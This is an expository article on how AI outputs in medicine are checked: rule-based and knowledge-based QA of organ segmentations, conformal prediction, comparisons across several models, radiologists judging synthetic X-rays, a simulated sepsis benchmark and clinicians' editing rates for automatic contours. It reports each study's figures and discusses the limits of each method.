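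*Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations* (Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues, 2024) applied four rules to 9.5 million structures that TotalSegmentator had outlined in more than 125,000 chest CT scans, too many to review by hand. Each structure had to end before the top and bottom of the scan, form one piece, lie on the correct side of the body and have a volume of at least 5 millilitres. Pass rates varied widely. For example, more than 98% of outlines of each heart chamber were in one piece, compared with 13% of outlines of the portal and splenic veins.

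Some bad outlines passed all four rules, including one in which TotalSegmentator had apparently labelled part of a vertebra as the twelfth rib. The volume rule can also reject good outlines. The researchers set its minimum at 5 millilitres because that is roughly the average volume of an adrenal gland, the smallest organ on their list. If that is the average, roughly half of healthy adrenal glands are smaller and will fail.

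### False alarms and misses

Measuring a checker's errors requires outlines that are known to be good or bad. Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, built a checker for 42 organs that planners outline before head and neck radiotherapy. It learned what is normal for each organ from outlines that staff at the Mayo Clinic had carefully reviewed. It flags an outline if the organ's volume, shape, position, brightness, number of pieces or distance from neighbouring organs looks wrong.

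They tested it on 2,005 good outlines from 49 patients and 37 bad ones, which a medical physicist had made by adding realistic mistakes to good outlines. These are the results for one version:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outlines | 226 | 1,779 | 2,005 |
| Bad outlines | 32 | 5 | 37 |

false-alarm rate = 226 / 2,005 = 11.3%

miss rate = 5 / 37 = 13.5%

With only 37 bad outlines, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%.

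How much a reviewer should trust a flag also depends on how common mistakes are. Brooks and colleagues estimate that one clinical outline in ten is wrong. At that rate, out of 1,000 outlines, the checker would flag about 86 of the 100 bad ones and 101 of the 900 good ones, so a little under half the flags would be real. If only one outline in 100 were wrong, about 7% of the flags would be real. The 226 false alarms also average between four and five per patient, enough to tempt a busy reviewer to ignore the flags.

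Counting pieces, the easiest rule to write, found only two of the 37 mistakes and raised 21 false alarms. Comparing organs with their neighbours found 17 and raised 36, while the learned ranges for single organs found the most. These proportions depend on which mistakes the physicist chose to imitate, though, and counting pieces would be more useful for a network that often drew stray islands.

### Running the rule on expert masks

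A developer can test the rule itself by running the checker on outlines that experts have already accepted. A flag then means that either the rule is too strict or the expert made a mistake. Some of the good outlines that Brooks and colleagues' checker flagged came from patients who had abnormal anatomy or were lying in an unusual position on the table. *Data integrity systems for organ contours in radiation therapy planning* gives a similar example, in which a rule limiting how far the spinal cord may extend within a slice can flag a correct outline in a patient with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine.

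In *Anatomy-Weighted CTDIvol from Routine CT Metadata*, Yamamoto (2026) checked automatic outlines of 12 abdominal organs in 40 CT scans. Fifteen flags concerned organs whose estimated mass was far from the reference value for a healthy adult. One was a spleen of 671 grams, 4.5 times the reference, and the scan showed that it was enlarged and correctly outlined. Another was a left kidney of 4.3 grams, which is too small for any adult, so that outline had failed. The same rule produced both flags, and the mass alone couldn't show whether the outline was wrong or the organ was unusual. Yamamoto describes the kidney as the only failed outline in the set, but acknowledges that such checks can't detect an outline that is a few millimetres too wide all the way round, so the set may contain other faulty outlines.

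Expert outlines are imperfect too. In *Auto-segmentation of organs-of-interest clinical acceptability & reproducibility framework*, experts rated 78% of the reference outlines of head and neck structures acceptable, compared with 52% of the AI's. If a rule flags a fifth of a collection's expert outlines, someone has to look at them before concluding that the rule is wrong.

A high pass rate on expert masks is also little evidence that a rule handles rare anatomy correctly. Suppose a rule passes 99% of 990 ordinary hearts and none of ten hearts with a hole between the ventricles. Its overall pass rate is 98%, which looks fine. The developer has to report results for the ten separately, which requires a collection of known variants, such as the CT scans with a labelled sixth lumbar vertebra.

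### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to output a region with a statistical guarantee that it contains most of the organ. Conformal prediction sets the region's size using scans that have expert masks but were not used in training.

Lowering the cut-off for a pixel's probability from the usual 0.5 makes the region larger, so it misses less of the organ. For each possible cut-off, the program calculates the share of the expert's organ that the region misses, averaged over the held-out scans. It then picks the highest cut-off for which this average is low enough. If α is the share that a new scan may miss on average, and n is the number of held-out scans, the requirement is:

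average share missed ≤ ((n + 1) / n) × α − 1/n

With 20 scans and α = 0.10, the average fraction of the organ missed must be at most 0.055. The limit is below 0.10 because it allows for the worst case, in which the region misses the next patient's organ completely. If the regions miss an average of 5.5% on the 20 scans and 100% on the next, the average over all 21 is exactly 10%. For α = 0.05, the average over the 20 scans can be at most 0.25%, so the regions become very large.

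Networks also tend to be overconfident, giving most pixels a probability near 0 or 1, so a small change in the cut-off can suddenly add a lot of background. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, smooth the probabilities first. DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, describes each pixel by a list of numbers, and the program finds the 20 pixels with the most similar lists. It replaces each pixel's probability with a weighted average over those 20, giving more weight to the closest matches, and does this ten times. This weakens an isolated confident mistake because similar pixels have different probabilities. The averaging is equivalent to a walker hopping at random between similar pixels, which is why the title mentions random walks.

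They compared this with the standard method on 20 held-out scans, with α = 0.10. Coverage is the average share of the expert-outlined organ that falls inside the region, and size is relative to the network's original mask.

| Structure | Network alone: Dice | Standard: coverage, size, Dice | Random walk: coverage, size, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle (ACDC) | 0.870 | 0.959, 1.88, 0.726 | 0.961, 1.36, 0.829 |
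| Right ventricle (ACDC) | 0.831 | 0.957, 2.39, 0.596 | 0.962, 1.35, 0.806 |
| Heart, ultrasound | 0.809 | 0.952, 1.39, 0.741 | 0.954, 1.23, 0.798 |
| Pancreas, CT | 0.635 | 0.936, 50.6, 0.118 | 0.923, 4.34, 0.496 |

Both methods met the 90% coverage guarantee, but for the pancreas the standard one needed a region 50 times the size of the original mask, which is too large to be useful to a surgeon. The random walk needed much less extra area. At the strictest setting, α = 0.05, its Dice score for the left ventricle was only 0.60, but the standard method's was 0.08.

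Gaillochet and colleagues write that their method maintains the required coverage, but at α = 0.20 it covered 78.0% of the pancreas on average, just under the promised 80%. With three runs and 100 test images, the shortfall could be due to chance. They also used the held-out scans to choose the random walk's settings, although the guarantee assumes that everything except the cut-off was fixed beforehand. They call the regions "anatomically valid", but they measured overlap and distance and never counted holes or pieces.

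### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over patients. Suppose the region covers 94% of the heart in 95 ordinary patients and 20% in five with a congenital defect. The average is just over 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the method fails all five. A patient can't tell from the guarantee which group they belong to. The 10% that the region may miss could also be a harmless rim or an entire thin branch.

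The average also covers many possible sets of held-out scans, but a hospital has only one. The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble the held-out ones, so it may not hold with a different scanner or a different mix of diseases.

A hospital could calibrate separately for an unusual group. With α = 0.05, that takes at least 19 scans with expert masks, which would be hard to find for a variant as rare as situs inversus.

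### Six models and no ground truth

Conformal prediction needs some expert masks. Without them, a developer can run several models on the same scan and look for disagreement. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues, in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, found that a discrepancy between two independently generated outlines is a strong sign that one is wrong.

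*In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 18 chest CT scans from four patients. For each of 24 structures, it measured each model's overlap with the consensus region, which all six models had labelled as that structure. The overlap (Dice score) was always above 0.95 for the lungs, but ranged from 0.65 to 0.95 for the ribs and from 0 to 0.95 for the vertebrae.

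A low score doesn't show which model is wrong. If one model labels the seventh thoracic vertebra as the eighth, the region that all six label as the eighth is almost empty, and every model scores near zero. The researchers therefore had to look at the images, and found that two versions of TotalSegmentator, Auto3DSeg and MultiTalent had merged vertebrae, numbered them wrongly or included parts of neighbouring vertebrae and ribs. All four were trained on the TotalSegmentator dataset, which has known faults in its vertebra labels. The other two models, MOOSE and CADS, made no drastic errors with the vertebrae, and the Dice scores between them were above 0.90.

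A majority vote could easily have produced the wrong result here, since four of the six models had been trained on the same faulty labels. Some disagreement came from different definitions rather than errors. Agreement on the heart was only moderate because CADS excludes the large vessels that the other models include.

MOOSE's lead developer had picked the scans to demonstrate it, so its clean record also deserves some caution. CADS's training data included 7,172 scans from the same lung-screening trial. Where MOOSE and CADS marked the edges of the vertebrae differently, the slices were too thick for an expert to tell which was right.

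Giebeler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an error that all the models share. If every model had learned from labels with no sixth lumbar vertebra, they would all misnumber the vertebrae of a patient who has one, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the numbering was correct.

### Radiologists judging generated X-rays

Many unstated rules can't be programmed, so only an expert can check them, by eye. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed three radiologists pairs of chest X-rays, one real and one generated, and asked which was generated. The radiologists, one with 13 years' experience and two in training, gave an answer 58.5% of the time. They were right in 50.4% of those cases, about what guessing would give.

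They did better on some kinds of image. When a diffusion model generated chest images with no lung opacity (an abnormal pale patch), they identified the fake in 80% of the cases where they made a decision, mostly because part of the lungs was cut off. Unnaturally dark lungs were another good clue.

Other clues misled the two trainees, who mistook real X-rays for fakes when the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips, because they didn't recognise the devices. In effect they were applying an unstated rule that unfamiliar objects don't belong in a chest, which was wrong for patients who had been operated on. A developer who removed every image the trainees distrusted would have discarded real X-rays of patients with implants.

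An image can look real without showing the abnormality it was meant to show. The researchers asked the same radiologists whether each image contained the intended abnormality. They saw lung opacity in 42% of the real X-rays that had it, 27% of the diffusion model's images meant to show it, and 7% of those from an older type of generator. The low figure for real X-rays suggests that images only 256 pixels across hid much of the detail radiologists normally use. That also makes the 50.4% weaker evidence of realism, since radiologists might have spotted more of the fakes at full size.

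### Simulated patients with a safety cost

A treatment policy is harder to check than a picture because its mistakes appear only in what happens to patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates those outcomes from old records, but its estimates for sepsis were unreliable, as described earlier. Another option is to test the policy on simulated patients.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built 770 simulated sepsis patients, each from one real patient's record in MIMIC-III. For each one, a network learned how six measurements change under given amounts of oxygen, vasopressor and fluid: two measures of blood oxygen, bilirubin, consciousness, urine output and lactate. Simple equations about physiology guide the learning. The policy earns a reward for keeping organ failure low, and there is a separate safety cost, which adds one point for each limit broken:

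- vasopressor dose at or above a set cap
- lactate at or above 4 mmol per litre
- oxygen saturation at or below 88%

The penalty for a patient with a lactate of 5 and a saturation of 85% is therefore 2 points, and it would still be 2 if the lactate were 15.

Reporting safety separately can reveal trade-offs that a single score would hide. In one test on 70 held-out patients, policies trained for groups of similar patients could either act at fixed times or choose when to act next. Choosing the time lowered the average organ-failure score from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time with lactate below 4 fell from 91.5% to 88.4%. Both changes are small compared with the differences between patients.

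Such a test can show whether a policy keeps its limits if patients behave like the simulator, but not whether they do. The sepsis simulator doesn't include blood pressure, which vasopressors are given to raise, and in its guiding equations vasopressors raise lactate. The organ-failure score also rises with the vasopressor dose. That makes sense when a doctor chooses the dose, because a high dose is a sign of failing circulation, but here the policy can improve the score just by giving less. A policy that withheld vasopressors from a patient in shock might look effective and safe, unless the harm showed up in one of the six measurements.

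More records of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because they show only how each patient responded to the treatment given, not how the patient would have responded to the alternatives a new policy might try. Wang and colleagues therefore describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not as a validated digital twin.

### How often clinicians make corrections

In routine work, clinicians check the output themselves. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, collected data from eight radiotherapy departments in England's National Health Service. Staff rated 396 sets of automatic organ outlines:

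| Edits needed | Share of sets |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| Minor | 64.4% |
| Moderate | 16.2% |
| Major | 3.5% |

No breast set needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head and neck sets needed the most editing. The scale had no option for rejecting a set and starting again, so the results don't show how often staff would have preferred to do that. Nobody rated manual outlines on the same scale, and a colleague's outlines might also have needed minor edits most of the time.

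Checking took up much of the time that automation saved. The software finished its outlines the day they were started, while outlining by hand took a median of three days. But review took a median of three days with the software instead of one, partly because departments booked review sessions in advance. The whole process from scan to first treatment took 17 days with AI and 15 without.

*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of automatic treatment planning for head and neck cancer at Stanford. Before the launch, five oncologists reviewed an automatic and a manual plan for each of ten past patients without knowing which was which. They found the automatic plans acceptable in 94% of 50 judgements and the manual ones in 86%. The manual plans were the hospital's own clinical plans for those patients,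 so even experts' plans failed expert review in seven of 50 judgements.

The researchers then compared 500 automatic plans from routine use with 500 earlier manual ones. The automatic plans gave lower doses to many organs, including a maximum brainstem dose that was 3.6 Gy lower, but the researchers don't report how often oncologists sent these plans back. That rate matters because approval in a test may not carry over to the clinic. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite work by McIntosh and colleagues in which physicians selected 83% of machine-made plans in a simulation, but only 61% when the choice decided how a patient would be treated.
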